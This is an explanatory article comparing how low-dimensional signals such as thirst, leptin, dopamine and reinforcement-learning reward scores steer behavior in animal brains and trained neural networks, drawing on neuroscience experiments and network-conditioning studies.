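# How coarse broadcast signals can steer fine-grained learned behavior

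## What is the puzzle of steering by a coarse signal?

Brains and artificial neural networks store what they have learned in the strengths of their connections, which number in the billions or more in the larger systems. Much simpler signals can redirect what such a system does. A change in a hormone turns an animal from one activity to another, and a single score at the end of a task changes how a language model (a network that produces text) approaches the next one. A *broadcast signal* is a signal of one or a few numbers that reaches many parts of a system in the same form. Its *receiver* is whatever it acts on, from one neuron to a whole network. How such a simple signal can control such a complex system is a question for both neuroscience and machine learning. Some AI safety researchers care about it because they want a narrow control channel that works reliably on a large learned system.

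### A thirsty mouse and a marked answer

Thirst begins with a small change in the blood. Osmolality, the concentration of dissolved particles, normally stays between 275 and 295 milliosmoles per kilogram in people, according to *The sensitivity of the human thirst response to changes in plasma osmolality*. *Hyponatremia in the intensive care unit* gives the rise needed to cause thirst as 5 to 10 units, which is roughly 2 to 4 percent. Two small structures near the midline of the brain, the subfornical organ and the organum vasculosum, detect this change. Most of the brain is behind a barrier that keeps out much of what is in the blood. Wang, Lv and colleagues (2023) explain in *The organum vasculosum of the lamina terminalis and subfornical organ* that these two structures lack this barrier and respond to both salt and angiotensin II, a hormone that rises when the body is short of fluid.

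Thirst affects activity across much of the brain. In *Thirst regulates motivated behavior through modulation of brainwide neural population dynamics*, Allen, Chen and colleagues (2019) gave thirsty mice one of two odors on each trial. Licking a spout delivered water after one odor but not after the other. Thirsty mice licked on nearly every water trial and held back after the other odor. Once they were sated, the water odor set off brief neural activity but no licking. When the researchers used light to activate thirst neurons in the subfornical organ of sated mice, the mice began licking for water again, and they stopped when the light went off.

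AI training shows the same imbalance. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how a model with 671 billion adjustable connections, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, was trained on questions in mathematics, coding and logic. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and each answer could run to 32,768 tokens (words or pieces of words), a limit the team later doubled. A program checked whether the final result was right and whether the answer followed a required format. Nobody graded the reasoning in between. During training, the model's success rate on a 2024 American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, and its answers grew longer and began to include checking and backtracking. Developers still train models this way. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the Beam model of November 2026 also learned from a correctness reward for each attempt, with an added penalty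 for length.

### Some vocabulary

A *weight*, also called a parameter in machine learning, is the strength of one connection in a network. Learning sets the weights, which then stay fixed while the network is in use. An *activation* is the momentary activity of a unit or layer in an artificial network, and it changes with every new input. The rough counterparts in a brain are the strength of a synapse and the firing of a neuron. The difference matters here because a signal can change the activations without changing any weights.

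A *policy* is the learned rule that maps situations to actions, such as licking in response to one odor and ignoring another. A *reward* is a number that scores how well things went, and learning adjusts the policy to collect more of it. A program computed the reward for DeepSeek, whereas an animal's brain circuits have to compute it from events such as the taste of water.

Hormones and neuromodulators carry much of the body's broadcast signaling. A *hormone* travels in the blood and acts wherever cells have receptors for it. A *neuromodulator*, such as dopamine or serotonin, changes how neurons respond to their other inputs rather than passing on a specific message itself. Some chemicals, such as noradrenaline, are both.

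### Dimensions, bits and reach

People who call a signal "coarse" or "low-bandwidth" may mean any of three quantities, and an argument that switches between them soon goes wrong.

A signal's *dimensions* are the separate numbers needed to describe it at one moment. Blood osmolality has one, and a color on a screen has three. Thirst depends on more than osmolality. Angiotensin II is a second input, and the mouth supplies others. Most drinking adjusts too fast for the blood to control it directly, and thirst neurons in the subfornical organ of mice combine signals from the mouth with information about the blood, according to *Thirst neurons anticipate the homeostatic consequences of eating and drinking*. But much of this input merges early. In rats, 64 percent of the neurons in the organum vasculosum respond to both salt and angiotensin II, according to *Neurochemical Aspects of the Role of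 Thirst in Body Fluid Homeostasis*. A downstream neuron cannot distinguish salt from angiotensin II by such a cell's firing alone.

*Bits* measure how much information a signal can carry. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. A single dimension can carry many bits or hardly any. A gauge with 1,024 levels that a receiver can tell apart carries up to 10 bits per reading, while an on-off switch carries at most one. The information carried over time also depends on how often the reading changes. A hormone that takes an hour to rise and fall delivers few fresh readings in a day, however finely cells can measure it.

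*Reach* is the number of receivers. A one-bit signal sent to a million neurons still carries only one bit, since every copy is the same. In the mouse experiment, thirst had a wide reach. Of the 23,881 neurons that Allen and colleagues recorded across 34 brain regions, 35 percent changed their resting activity as the animals went from thirsty to sated, before any odor arrived. Most of those neurons cannot have sampled the blood themselves, so the signal must have reached them largely indirectly, through a few specialized cells. When the researchers induced thirst with light, the mice licked even though activity in some of the highest-level cortical regions still looked like that of a sated animal, so the reach was incomplete.

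So a signal can have one dimension, carry a fraction of a bit and reach a third of the brain. DeepSeek's correctness score is an extreme example of such a signal. It is a single number with two possible values, and the training procedure applies it to the entire network.

### Selecting and teaching

The signal had different lasting effects in the mouse and the language model. The mice already knew which odor meant water, and they acted on that knowledge when they were thirsty, whether the thirst was natural or induced by light, but not when they were sated. This is *selecting*, in which the signal changes what a system does now without changing its weights. Allen and colleagues did not measure the strength of connections, but relearning is a poor explanation for behavior that returns when a light is turned on and stops when it is turned off. In *teaching*, the signal changes the weights.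 DeepSeek's score did this, and the finished model still reasons at length with no grader present.

How long an effect lasts is a useful clue to whether a signal changed a circuit's activity or its weights, but it does not define the difference. A brief signal can start a pattern of activity that outlasts the signal without changing any weights, and a newly learned change in the weights can fade. One chemical may also have both effects, as many neuroscientists believe dopamine does.

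Selecting a stored behavior can take far fewer bits than describing it. Suppose a system stores eight behaviors. Three yes-or-no choices are enough to single out any one of them, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. In general, picking one of N equally likely options takes log₂ N bits, however complicated the options are. If each behavior would take a billion bits to write out in full, the system stores eight billion bits, but the message that selects one is still three bits long. That message cannot select a ninth behavior.

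A stored item can also be a whole policy. Thirst made the mice lick at one odor and hold back at the other, but their ability to tell the odors apart came from learning, not from the thirst signal. At the level of this task, one bit (thirsty or sated) switched a rule on or off, and the rule determined the response to each odor.

Teaching looks much worse on the same accounting. A right-or-wrong score for one answer carries at most one bit, and it reaches that maximum only when both outcomes are equally likely. If the chance of a right answer is p, the average information in the score is

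−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

At a success rate of 15.6 percent, where DeepSeek's model began on the competition problems, a right-or-wrong score carries about 0.62 bits on average. At 1 percent it carries 0.08. A common way of using such scores, comparing answers to the same question, has a related weakness. In *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (2026), a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and any other answer gets 0, and the model learns from the difference between each answer's reward and the group's average. If the answers are all right or all wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from correctness.

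On the other side of the ledger stand 671 billion weights. Merely to specify "up" or "down" for each of them independently would take 671 billion bits, for a single adjustment. DeepSeek's run had 10,400 steps with 512 answers in each, or about 5.3 million answers, so the correctness scores supplied at most 5.3 million bits in total. That is one bit for every 126,000 weights or so. (The layout check adds a little and does not alter the picture.)

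### Where the rest comes from

In both kinds of steering, the signal supplies little of the information needed, and the rest comes from the structure of the receiver.

The mouse recordings hint at this. Of the neurons whose resting activity tracked satiety, 3,811 fired more as the animals became sated and 4,584 fired less. Since the same change in the body had opposite effects on different cells, a cell's response must depend on its position in the circuit and its connections. In the language model, much of the relevant structure was in place before reinforcement learning (training by reward) began. The network had already trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, including a good deal of mathematics and code, and DeepSeek-AI concludes that such models have substantial potential for reasoning at that stage. The learning procedure also contributes, because each update uses the question, the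 model's answers and a calculation of how each weight affected those answers, none of which is included in the count of one bit per answer.

Crediting the receiver could account for any outcome, so it explains something only when we can name the structure in the receiver that is responsible. If the signal is used to select behavior, we need to identify what the system has stored and how one number switches it on. If it is used to teach, we need to explain how a score that is identical for every weight produces a different change in each.

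### Millidge's version of the puzzle

Hunger and thirst raise a harder problem, because a signal that ought to teach behavior appears to select it instead. Beren Millidge, a researcher who has worked in both neuroscience and machine learning, describes the problem in a blog post, *Hedonic loops taming RL* (2023), using feeding as his example. The hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, monitors the body's food supply and sends signals to dopamine neurons, and these signals presumably make food more or less rewarding. The puzzle, in his words, is "how exactly does modulating the reward signal lead to rapid and flexible changes" in what the animal does.

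The puzzle comes from the standard account of dopamine, in which dopamine neurons signal a *reward prediction error*, roughly the gap between how well things are going and how well the brain had predicted they would go. A group of deep brain structures called the basal ganglia uses these errors to learn a policy and a *value function*, which is a learned estimate of the future reward to expect from a situation. The learning is "model-free", meaning that it works by trial and error, without imagining consequences. It produces a compressed summary of a great deal of experience with one particular reward, so the summary is out of date if the reward changes.

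In a toy case, an animal has two levers, one for water and one for food. It learns while thirsty, when water is worth 1 and food is worth 0, so the levers end up with those values. Then it becomes hungry and the rewards swap. If each try moves a lever's value one tenth of the way toward the reward it just brought, the water lever still leads by 0.53 to 0.47 after six tries of each, and the food lever overtakes it only on the seventh. Real behavior involves long chains of actions, which would take far longer to relearn. Yet a hungry animal can change its behavior without first unlearning its old habits in this way.

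One reply is that animals plan. They know that the food lever gives food, so they can work out what to do whenever their needs change. Millidge thinks this is insufficient. Needs change constantly, and if only planning could adjust to them, the model-free system would be worse than useless, because it would keep favouring actions that suited the animal's earlier needs. He adds that insects regulate their needs without a cortex and, he says, entirely by model-free learning. He asserts this last point more than he argues for it, though much of his case depends on it.

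A reader of the cross-posted version, *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL*, suggested a simpler explanation, in which the state of the body is one more input to the policy. An animal could then learn "when the stomach is empty, seek food" just as it learns "when the light is green, press", through ordinary learning and with no change to the reward function. Millidge agreed that this is possible and probably part of the explanation. But he said it works only for bodily states in which the animal has had practice, and he pointed to experiments in which animals changed their preferences on entering a state of need they had never experienced. Another commenter took the same experiments as evidence for planning after all, and Millidge disagreed.

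He proposes that the brain learns a separate value function for each kind of reward and adds them up with adjustable weights, and he hopes that something similar could make AI systems easier to control. Whether or not this proposal is correct, his argument implies that the mechanism must change a learned policy at once, without retraining, even in bodily states the animal has never been in before. It must also allow smooth shifts in the balance between needs. If he is right about insects, it must be simple enough to run in a fly's brain.

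## How does one chemical change what a neural circuit does?

Crabs and lobsters have a cluster of about 30 neurons that moves the stomach. Chemicals that reach the cluster can change its rhythm within minutes, without any retraining. Biologists can identify each neuron and have mapped the connections between them, so they can trace a chemical's effect on the cells and then on the movement. This is much harder in mammals, but experiments on hunger and aggression in mice have now traced much of the path from chemical to behavior.

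### From release to response

Ordinary transmitters such as glutamate cross a narrow gap to a neighboring cell and act within milliseconds. Neuromodulators often travel further. One released near a synapse may spread to cells that have no direct connection with the neuron that released it. Hormones travel even further, through the blood.

The chemical acts only on cells that have a matching *receptor*, a protein that binds it. Most receptors for neuromodulators set off reactions inside the cell that alter its other proteins, rather than passing electrical current themselves. The effects therefore build up over seconds or minutes and can last for hours.

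Some of those other proteins are ion channels, pores that let charged atoms through the cell's membrane. They govern how easily a neuron fires and in what pattern, and changing them can make a neuron that fires steadily fire in bursts instead. The neuron's *gain*, which is how strongly its output responds to a change in input, can change too. The chemical can also strengthen or weaken synapses while it is present. This is still selecting rather than teaching, as long as the synapses return to their learned strengths once the chemical is gone. Dopamine does nearly all of this in the stomach circuit of crabs and lobsters. It alters at least four kinds of ion current, the strength of synapses and even the place on the nerve fiber where impulses start, according to *Dopamine*, a review of the chemical's effects on circuits for movement.

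A uniform chemical can have a patterned effect because cells differ in their receptors. Suppose the chemical has the same level, m, everywhere, and neuron i has a sensitivity sᵢ that depends on its receptors and on what they do inside the cell. As a rough approximation,

new gain of neuron i = old gain × (1 + sᵢm).

If three neurons each have a gain of 1 and their sensitivities are 0.5, 0 and −0.5, raising m from 0 to 1 changes their gains to 1.5, 1 and 0.5. An input that used to make each of them fire 10 times a second now makes them fire 15, 10 and 5 times a second. The neurons respond differently to the same change in m because each already had its own sensitivity to the chemical.

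In the formula, raising m moves all the gains further along one fixed path, and no level of this chemical will raise the gain of all three neurons. Real receptors can bend this path, but there is still only one. *Activation of high and low affinity dopamine receptors generates a closed loop* describes lobster neurons with some dopamine receptors that respond to low concentrations and others that need high ones, so a surge of dopamine can have a different effect from a steady low level.

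### Two rhythms from one set of connections

The stomach circuit of crabs and lobsters is the *stomatogastric ganglion*. It has 26 to 30 neurons, depending on the species, and produces two rhythms, according to *Innexin Expression in Electrically Coupled Motor Circuits*. The pyloric rhythm filters food and repeats about once a second. The gastric mill rhythm chews food and takes 5 to 15 seconds per cycle.

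Three neurons set the pace of the pyloric rhythm. Electrical junctions couple them so strongly that they burst together. *Two central pattern generators from the crab, Cancer borealis, respond robustly and differentially to extreme extracellular pH* explains that each burst inhibits two other types of neuron, which therefore fire out of phase with the pacemakers. Eve Marder's work on this ganglion showed that neuromodulators can change what a circuit does. When Marder, now at Brandeis University, began her career, most neuroscientists thought a circuit's connections fixed its output, according to *Women in Neuroscience*, but she questioned this idea.

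The pyloric rhythm runs all the time, but the gastric mill rhythm needs a modulatory input. *Coupling between fast and slow oscillator circuits in Cancer borealis is temperature-compensated* describes how researchers can start it by stimulating certain neurons in nearby ganglia that send modulators to the stomach circuit. Some neurons then leave one rhythm and join the other, so the circuit has no fixed border between a filtering part and a chewing part. Even the pyloric rhythm depends on its chemical surroundings. In *Quantitative Reevaluation of the Effects of Short- and Long-Term Removal of Descending Modulatory Inputs*, Hamood, Haddad and colleagues (2015) cut off the modulatory input in crabs. The rhythm slowed within 30 minutes, the neurons fired at different points in the cycle, and both changes persisted.

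The wiring diagram did not predict this behavior, partly because neurons in the ganglion often affect one another by several routes at once. Some pairs have both an electrical junction, which tends to make them fire together, and inhibitory synapses, which tend to keep them apart. The outcome depends on the relative strength of the two, which modulators change. *Activity-dependent neuromodulation and calcium homeostasis cooperate to produce robust and modulable neuronal function* (2026) uses a simple model of such a circuit, in which a fifth neuron connects a fast pair and a slow pair. In simulations of this kind of network, the fifth neuron can switch from one rhythm to the other with no change in the wiring, after a change in the strength of the electrical junctions, of the inhibition that reaches it, or of the inhibition within each pair.

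Another reason a wiring map is not enough to explain what a circuit does is that modulators act on cells without forming synapses there, so electron microscopy does not show their targets. *Beyond the connectome* (2012) draws the same conclusion from worms, flies and the vertebrate retina. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since the mid-1980s. The neurons that sense a touch on its tail make 31 synapses onto 11 classes of neuron. Only one of those classes is essential for the worm's escape, and the touch neurons make only four synapses onto it, so counting synapses would not have identified it. The map still limits what modulators can do, because they can only work with cells and connections that exist.

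A chemical that alters so many properties of a circuit could easily break it. Dopamine seems to help prevent this in lobsters, where its receptors help keep two ion currents in a constant ratio. Combining several modulators may also help. In *Convergent Comodulation Reduces Interindividual Variability of Circuit Output*, combinations at moderate concentrations made the pyloric rhythms of different animals more alike.

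### From body fat to food seeking

A hungry mammal has to find food that may be in a different place each time, so repeating a movement isn't enough. Much of the drive to find food comes from AgRP neurons, a small group of cells in the hypothalamus named after agouti-related protein, which they release. They also release neuropeptide Y (NPY) and the inhibitory transmitter GABA.

Body fat releases the hormone *leptin* into the blood, and larger fat stores release more. Leptin quiets the AgRP neurons but excites the POMC neurons, which sit among them and suppress eating. During a fast, leptin falls while ghrelin, a hormone from the stomach, rises, and the AgRP neurons become steadily more active.

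AgRP neurons send fibers to several other regions, including the paraventricular nucleus, a part of the hypothalamus that helps control appetite. There the AgRP protein acts against a satiety signal from the POMC neurons, as *The role of epigenetics in hypothalamic energy balance control* explains. The animal looks for food and eats, though nothing in its blood specifies where the food is or how to get it. Its hormones then return to their earlier levels, and the AgRP neurons quiet down. This is a negative feedback loop, in which the response to a shortage removes it.

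Two groups tested the middle of this loop in 2011 by activating the neurons in animals that had no need to eat. Aponte, Atasoy and Sternson (2011), in *AGRP neurons are sufficient to orchestrate feeding behavior rapidly and without training*, made the neurons sensitive to light. Activating only 800 of them made mice eat voraciously within minutes. The mice ate more when the light pulses were more frequent or lasted longer, or when more neurons responded to them, so the signal affected how much the mice ate as well as whether they ate. It made them eat rather than drink, and it worked without training or earlier exposure to the light.

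A drug did the same job in Krashes, Koda and colleagues (2011), *Rapid, reversible activation of AgRP neurons drives feeding behavior in mice*. The researchers used a gene-carrying virus to give the AgRP neurons an artificial receptor that responds to the drug but not to the body's own chemicals. They then injected the drug into the belly, and it spread through the body. This is a very clean case of a uniform chemical with a patterned effect, because the researchers chose which cells could respond. Control mice received the same virus but lacked the genetic switch needed to make the receptor.

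The mice had plenty of food and received the drug in the daytime, when mice normally eat little. In the first half hour, those with the receptor ate nearly four times as much as the controls. For another test, the team trained mice, without the drug, to poke their noses into a port for a food pellet. The number of pokes required for each pellet then rose from one to four, then seven, and so on. On the drug, well-fed mice kept poking about as long as they did after a 24-hour fast. When there was no food in the cage, the drug made mice run around for hours, dig and visit the places where food had been. It did not make the same mice more active in this way when food was available.

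The nose-poke test is the best evidence here for selection. While the neurons were not under artificial control, the mice had learned what a poke was worth, and the drug then made them use that knowledge. The drug could hardly have taught them about the port, since it acted on the same cells whether the mouse was at a port, beside a full food tray or in an empty cage.

The mice gained 4.6 grams, 2.9 of them fat, over five days of twice-daily injections, and lost all of it within five days of stopping. When the neurons had a different artificial receptor that silenced them, the same drug made mice eat less at the start of the night, when they usually eat.

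Natural hunger is more complicated than these experiments suggest. AgRP neurons go quiet within seconds when a hungry mouse sees or smells food, often before it eats. If they drive eating, their effect must outlast their firing. *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* argues that it does, and *Sustained NPY signaling enables AgRP neurons to drive feeding* attributes this lasting effect to NPY. Yet mice born without the gene for either NPY or the AgRP protein eat normally, while destroying the neurons in adult mice causes severe loss of appetite. Mice that grow up without one of these chemicals may compensate for its absence, so their normal eating is weak evidence that the chemical does nothing in a normal adult.

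Drugs that imitate gut hormones called incretins seem to act partly through the same cells. In *Incretin receptor agonism rapidly inhibits AgRP neurons to suppress food intake*, these drugs reduced eating in mice, and stimulating the AgRP neurons with light restored some of it. The drugs probably act elsewhere too, since the recovery was only partial and the stimulation might make any mouse eat more.

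### Aggression along a line

With hunger, researchers could find one type of cell and turn it on, but aggression in male mice depends on a part of the hypothalamus, called VMHvl, where the cells' roles are harder to tell apart. VMHvl has many receptors for the sex hormones estrogen and progesterone. Silencing it stops males from attacking other males, and activating it can make them attack females or even inanimate objects, according to *Ventromedial Hypothalamus and the Generation of Aggression*. But few of its neurons fire specifically during an attack.

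David Anderson's laboratory at Caltech looked for the answer in the activity of the whole population. Nair, Karigo and colleagues (2023), in *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state*, analyzed recordings from six males as they met intruders. They fitted a mathematical model that summarized the activity of many neurons in seven or eight dimensions and estimated how quickly activity in each dimension fades. If activity starts at x(0) and no further input arrives, then after time t it is

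x(t) = x(0) e^(−t/τ),

where τ is the time constant. With a τ of 5 seconds, only 2 percent of the activity remains after 20 seconds. With a τ of 100 seconds, 82 percent does. One dimension in the mice had a time constant of over 100 seconds, much longer than any of the others.

This is characteristic of an approximate *line attractor*. The state of all the neurons is like a ball in a long valley with a level floor. If the ball is pushed up the side, it rolls back down, but if it is pushed along the floor, it stays where it stops, so its position along the valley can store a number. In a perfect line attractor the stored number would never fade, but in the mice it faded slowly, as if the floor sloped slightly.

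The position on the line tracked how far a fight had escalated. On a scale from 0 to 1, it averaged 0.30 while a mouse sniffed the intruder, 0.66 while the mouse mounted the intruder to assert dominance and 0.82 during attacks. It stayed high between attacks. When the researchers removed one intruder and brought in another 30 to 60 seconds later, the newcomer briefly pushed the activity off the line, but the activity then returned to almost the same point. About 20 percent of the recorded neurons contributed to this slow signal. Across 14 mice, those that spent more of their time attacking had longer time constants, and the relationship accounted for 77 percent of the variation.

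All this came from a model fitted to recordings, so the slow signal might have come from somewhere else in the brain. *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state* (Vinograd, Nair and colleagues, 2024) tested this by stimulating the neurons directly. Mice cannot fight with their heads held still under a microscope, but many of the same neurons are active when a mouse watches others fight, so the team identified the neurons that contributed most to the line while mice watched a fight. Once the fighters were gone, the team activated five of these neurons with a laser, in 2-second pulses 20 seconds apart. Activity moved further along the line with each pulse, up to the third, and did not fall back to its starting level between pulses. When the team stimulated five neurons from a faster dimension, activity left the line briefly and then returned.

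The line attractor therefore seems to arise at least partly within this region. The stimulated mice did not visibly change their behavior, so the experiment did not show that moving along the attractor makes a mouse more aggressive.

A modulator could help to keep this activity going. In *A line attractor encoding a persistent internal state requires neuropeptide signaling*, Mountoufaris, Nair and colleagues used gene editing in adult mice to disrupt these neurons' receptors for oxytocin and vasopressin, which are *neuropeptides*, small protein-like molecules that often act slowly. The mice attacked less, and the line attractor disappeared. Overall activity fell only slightly, and the neurons largely kept their preferences for particular behaviors and for males or females. In the formula, losing these signals mainly shortened τ, so the circuit held on to its input for less time while most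 of its responses stayed intact. But the experiment disrupted both kinds of receptor together, so it cannot separate their effects, and it cannot show whether a rise in either chemical would push a mouse further along the line.

Female mice have a similar line for sexual receptivity, and it appears to depend on their hormones. Caltech's *Decoding the Hidden Signals of Aggression and Arousal in the Brain* reports that the line showed up only during the receptive phase of the reproductive cycle, although the neurons' overall activity was about the same in the non-receptive phase. *Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor* reports that when researchers briefly inhibited the region with light, activity left the line and then returned to the nearest point on it.

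*The neural computation of affective internal states in the hypothalamus* (Nair, Vinograd and colleagues, 2025), a review from the same laboratory, proposes that approximate line attractors may encode the intensity and duration of such states more generally. It does not settle how cells and circuits produce these attractors. Connections among the neurons and slow chemical signals probably both contribute, and Vinograd and colleagues' simulations matched their data best when they included both. However, Nair and colleagues found no line attractor in the medial preoptic area, a nearby region that helps control mating. Activity there was fast and tied to particular actions.

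### How global are these signals?

Many of these chemicals do not reach the whole brain or arrive everywhere in the same form, so "broadcast signal" may be too broad a term for them. In crabs, a modulator can reach the stomach circuit as a hormone in the blood or from the endings of particular neurons. Blitz (2023), in *Neural circuit regulation by identified modulatory projection neurons*, points out that bathing a circuit in a modulator does not always have the same effect as having neurons release it. Those neurons often release several transmitters at once, and feedback from the circuit can alter their release. Even in the crab's heart circuit, which has only nine neurons, where a modulator is released may matter, according to *Localization of chemical synapses and modulatory release sites in the cardiac ganglion*.

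The objection is right about reach, but releasing several transmitters undermines the idea of a coarse signal less than it seems to. If one neuron's firing rate governs the release of three chemicals, the signal still has one dimension at its source, even if the mixture changes with the rate. Local feedback is a more serious problem. If the circuit changes how much each ending releases, different cells receive different signals, and one number no longer describes them. Coarseness therefore has to be measured, and it may differ between a hormone and a neuromodulator, or between two uses of the same chemical. Leptin in the blood is close to a true broadcast, while oxytocin may be much more local. Editing the genes for oxytocin receptors does not reveal where the oxytocin came from.

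Some signals appear to act across the whole brain. *Understanding cognitive processes across spatial scales of the brain* (Song, Park and Rosenberg) contrasts sensation and movement, which depend on relatively local activity, with arousal and vigilance, which involve large-scale changes driven by neuromodulators. *The brain that controls itself* (Müller, Munn and Shine, 2025) argues that neurons with widely spreading fibers, including those that release neuromodulators, tune the brain much as a small change in temperature can turn water from liquid to gas without directing any single molecule.

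Their evidence comes mainly from simulations. In one model of the cortex and the thalamus (a relay deep in the brain), the researchers gradually strengthened a diffuse signal to all regions. When the signal was weak, activity stayed in small patches, and the response to a stimulus died away. When it was very strong, any stimulus set off the whole network, and different stimuli became impossible to tell apart. In between, distant regions worked together and the network still responded differently to different stimuli, so in this model strengthening the coarse signal helped only up to a point.

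The temperature comparison leaves out receptors, however. Heat acts on all water molecules alike, while leptin excites some neurons and inhibits others. Müller and colleagues partly allow for this, since the diffuse signal in their model affected some regions more than others. Testing the idea in a living brain is difficult because damage to these widely spreading neurons often disrupts consciousness, and researchers can rarely record enough of the brain while they manipulate them. The neurons that tune the brain also receive input from it, whereas water has no influence on the stove that heats it, and Müller and colleagues do not know whether the physics of external controls still applies.

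## How can one number switch a trained network between behaviors?

A hormone can affect neurons differently because they have different receptors. Artificial networks allow a stricter test, because a researcher can make every connection equally sensitive to a signal that is just one number. Such a signal can still change the network's behavior, and even reverse it. In nearly all the successful cases, though, the signal was already present while the network was learning.

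In machine learning, *conditioning* means making a network's behavior depend on an extra input or control variable. The variable can enter the calculation at several points.

### Where the signal enters

A unit in an artificial network multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and an offset b, and passes the total through a fixed curve f. Its output is

h = f(w·x + b),

where x stands for the inputs and w·x for their weighted sum. Let m be the signal. The simplest way to condition the unit is to treat m as one more input, with a learned weight d:

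h = f(w·x + b + dm).

The term dm adds the same amount to the total whatever the other inputs are. It can still change how the unit responds to them, because f is not a straight line. For example, if f is zero for every negative total, a large negative dm switches the unit off.

A designer can also leave the unit alone and alter its output:

h′ = γ(m)h + β(m).

Here γ scales the output, β shifts it, and training determines how both depend on m. FiLM (feature-wise linear modulation) works this way. When γ is 0, the unit's output has no effect on later layers, and when γ is negative, that effect reverses. For each setting of m, a layer of 1,000 units needs only 2,000 values of γ and β, whereas full connections between two such layers require a million weights.

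Changing the gain multiplies the total before it reaches the curve:

h = f(g(m)(w·x + b)).

A higher gain makes the unit respond more sharply to small differences in its input.

Finally, m can change the weights themselves, so that w becomes w(m). *Walking the Weight Manifold* (Benjamin, Daruwalla and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a generalization of FiLM and similar methods. The crudest version multiplies every weight by the same factor, which seems unlikely to do more than make the network's responses stronger or weaker.

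### Doubling every weight

A three-unit circuit shows why it can do more than that. An input unit sends the value 1 to an output unit through a weight of 2 and to an inhibitory unit through a weight of 1. The inhibitory unit connects to the output unit through a weight of −3. The inhibitory unit's activity is the amount by which its input exceeds 1, or zero if it does not. The output unit fires if its total input is above 1.

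With these weights the inhibitory unit receives exactly 1 and stays silent. The output unit receives 2, so it fires.

If all three weights double, the inhibitory unit receives 2, so its activity is 1. The output unit receives 4 from the input unit and −6 from the inhibitory unit, a total of −2, so it is silent. The decision has flipped, even though the input is the same and every weight changed in the same proportion. This is possible because the thresholds did not double with the weights, so the inhibitory unit crossed its threshold only at the higher setting.

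### One factor and two sets of responses

Tsuda, Pate and colleagues, in *Neuromodulators generate multiple context-relevant behaviors in a recurrent neural network*, tested the same idea on networks of 200 simulated neurons, of which 80 percent were excitatory and the rest inhibitory. The networks were *recurrent*, meaning that their neurons feed back onto one another. The summed input x to each neuron follows

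τ dx/dt = −x + Wr + input + noise,

where r is the neurons' firing rates, W the weights between them and τ a time constant.

In each one-second trial, the network received either a pulse or nothing. With the weights at their normal values, it had to answer a pulse with +1 ("go") and no pulse with 0 ("no-go"). With every weight in W multiplied by 0.5, it had to answer a pulse with 0 and no pulse with −1. An unmodulated network cannot do both, because each stimulus would need two different answers. Ten networks trained on both conditions together learned to give the first set of answers at full weight and the second at half weight.

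The exact amplifying factor mattered little as long as it was present in training. Networks learned the task perfectly with every amplifying factor tested, from 1.5 to 9. Weakening the weights worked only within limits. Dividing them by 1.11 did not separate the two conditions enough, and dividing them by 100 nearly silenced the connections.

Although every connection changed in the same proportion, the effect on activity differed between neurons. Suppose one neuron receives 10 units of excitation and 8 of inhibition, and another receives 8 and 10. Doubling all the weights moves the first neuron's net input from 2 to 4 and the second's from −2 to −4, so the first becomes more active and the second less. Those changes then spread through the feedback connections. In one network, modulation made one group of inhibitory neurons suppress two other groups more strongly and release a third from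 inhibition. The wiring alone produced these different effects, whereas in the stomach circuit of crabs and lobsters, differences in receptors also help a uniform chemical signal affect neurons differently.

Tsuda and colleagues argue that scaling the weights is a different mechanism from changing the gain. They compare the two at a fixed value of x, where doubling the weights can double what a neuron passes on, while no gain can push its firing rate above the ceiling. But x changes too once the network is running. If every neuron has gain g, the equation without noise is

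τ dx/dt = −x + Wf(gx) + input,

and substituting u = gx gives

τ du/dt = −u + gWf(u) + g × input.

Raising every neuron's gain has the same effect on firing rates as scaling every weight and the outside input by the same factor. When a signal reaches the whole network, the two mechanisms are more similar than the paper implies. They differ when the signal reaches only some neurons, because gain then changes the input those neurons receive, while the paper's method changes the output they send.

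The researchers also modulated parts of the network, multiplying the weights of a group containing a tenth of its neurons by 2.5. With a different group for each behavior, a single network could learn all nine ways to assign three possible answers to two stimuli. But the signal is no longer one number sent everywhere, because something has to choose which of the nine groups receives it.

When a single factor acted on the whole network, the limit was much lower. All five networks learned three behaviors at three levels of the factor, but none of five learned four behaviors, and attempts at five and nine also failed. A number with nine distinguishable levels carries enough information to pick out nine behaviors, so the limit was in how many behaviors these networks, trained in this way, could store along a single line of scaled weights.

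The January 2022 version of Tsuda and colleagues' preprint has "hypertubes" in its title, and the September 2024 revision has "hyperchannels" instead. Both words refer to the separate bundles of paths that the network's activity follows with and without the modulator.

### The same dose in different networks

Tsuda and colleagues trained 29 networks with factors of 1 and 9, then tested them at factors in between, where training had not specified the behavior. The response to a pulse moved from "go" to "no-go" through intermediate values, gradually in some networks and almost like a switch in others. The factor that produced half of the full effect ranged from 2.1 to 6.5 across networks.

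If the inhibitory weight in the three-unit circuit is changed from −3 to −2, the circuit still fires at normal weights and stays silent at doubled weights, so testing only those two settings would not distinguish it from the old one. But when the weights are multiplied by 1.5, the output unit receives 0.75 in the old circuit and stays silent, while in the new one it receives 1.5 and fires. The old circuit stops firing at a factor of about 1.43 and the new one at about 1.71.

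In the larger networks, sensitivity depended partly on the direction in which a small dose first moved the activity. A low dose was enough if the activity moved straight toward the full-dose pattern, but the network needed more if the activity first moved sideways. Networks with a longer tail of strong excitatory weights also tended to be less sensitive.

Patients vary widely in their response to psychiatric drugs, and one standard explanation is that their bodies break the drugs down at different rates. In the simulated networks, differences in wiring alone produced large differences in sensitivity, since the networks had no metabolism and every connection received the same dose. The study measured no drugs or patients, so it can't show whether wiring has the same effect in people. Sensitivity may also vary less among brains than among these networks, because a brain experiences intermediate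 levels of its own neuromodulators and can learn from the results, while the networks had no training between the two extremes.

The researchers also injected a simulated electric current into the modulated neurons in place of the chemical, and this too pushed behavior toward the other set of answers. Across 30 networks, however, sensitivity to the current showed no significant correlation with sensitivity to the factor. This fits the equations, since a current adds to a neuron's input while the factor multiplies the signals neurons send. The researchers suggest that the result may help explain why some patients who do not respond to drugs improve with deep brain stimulation.

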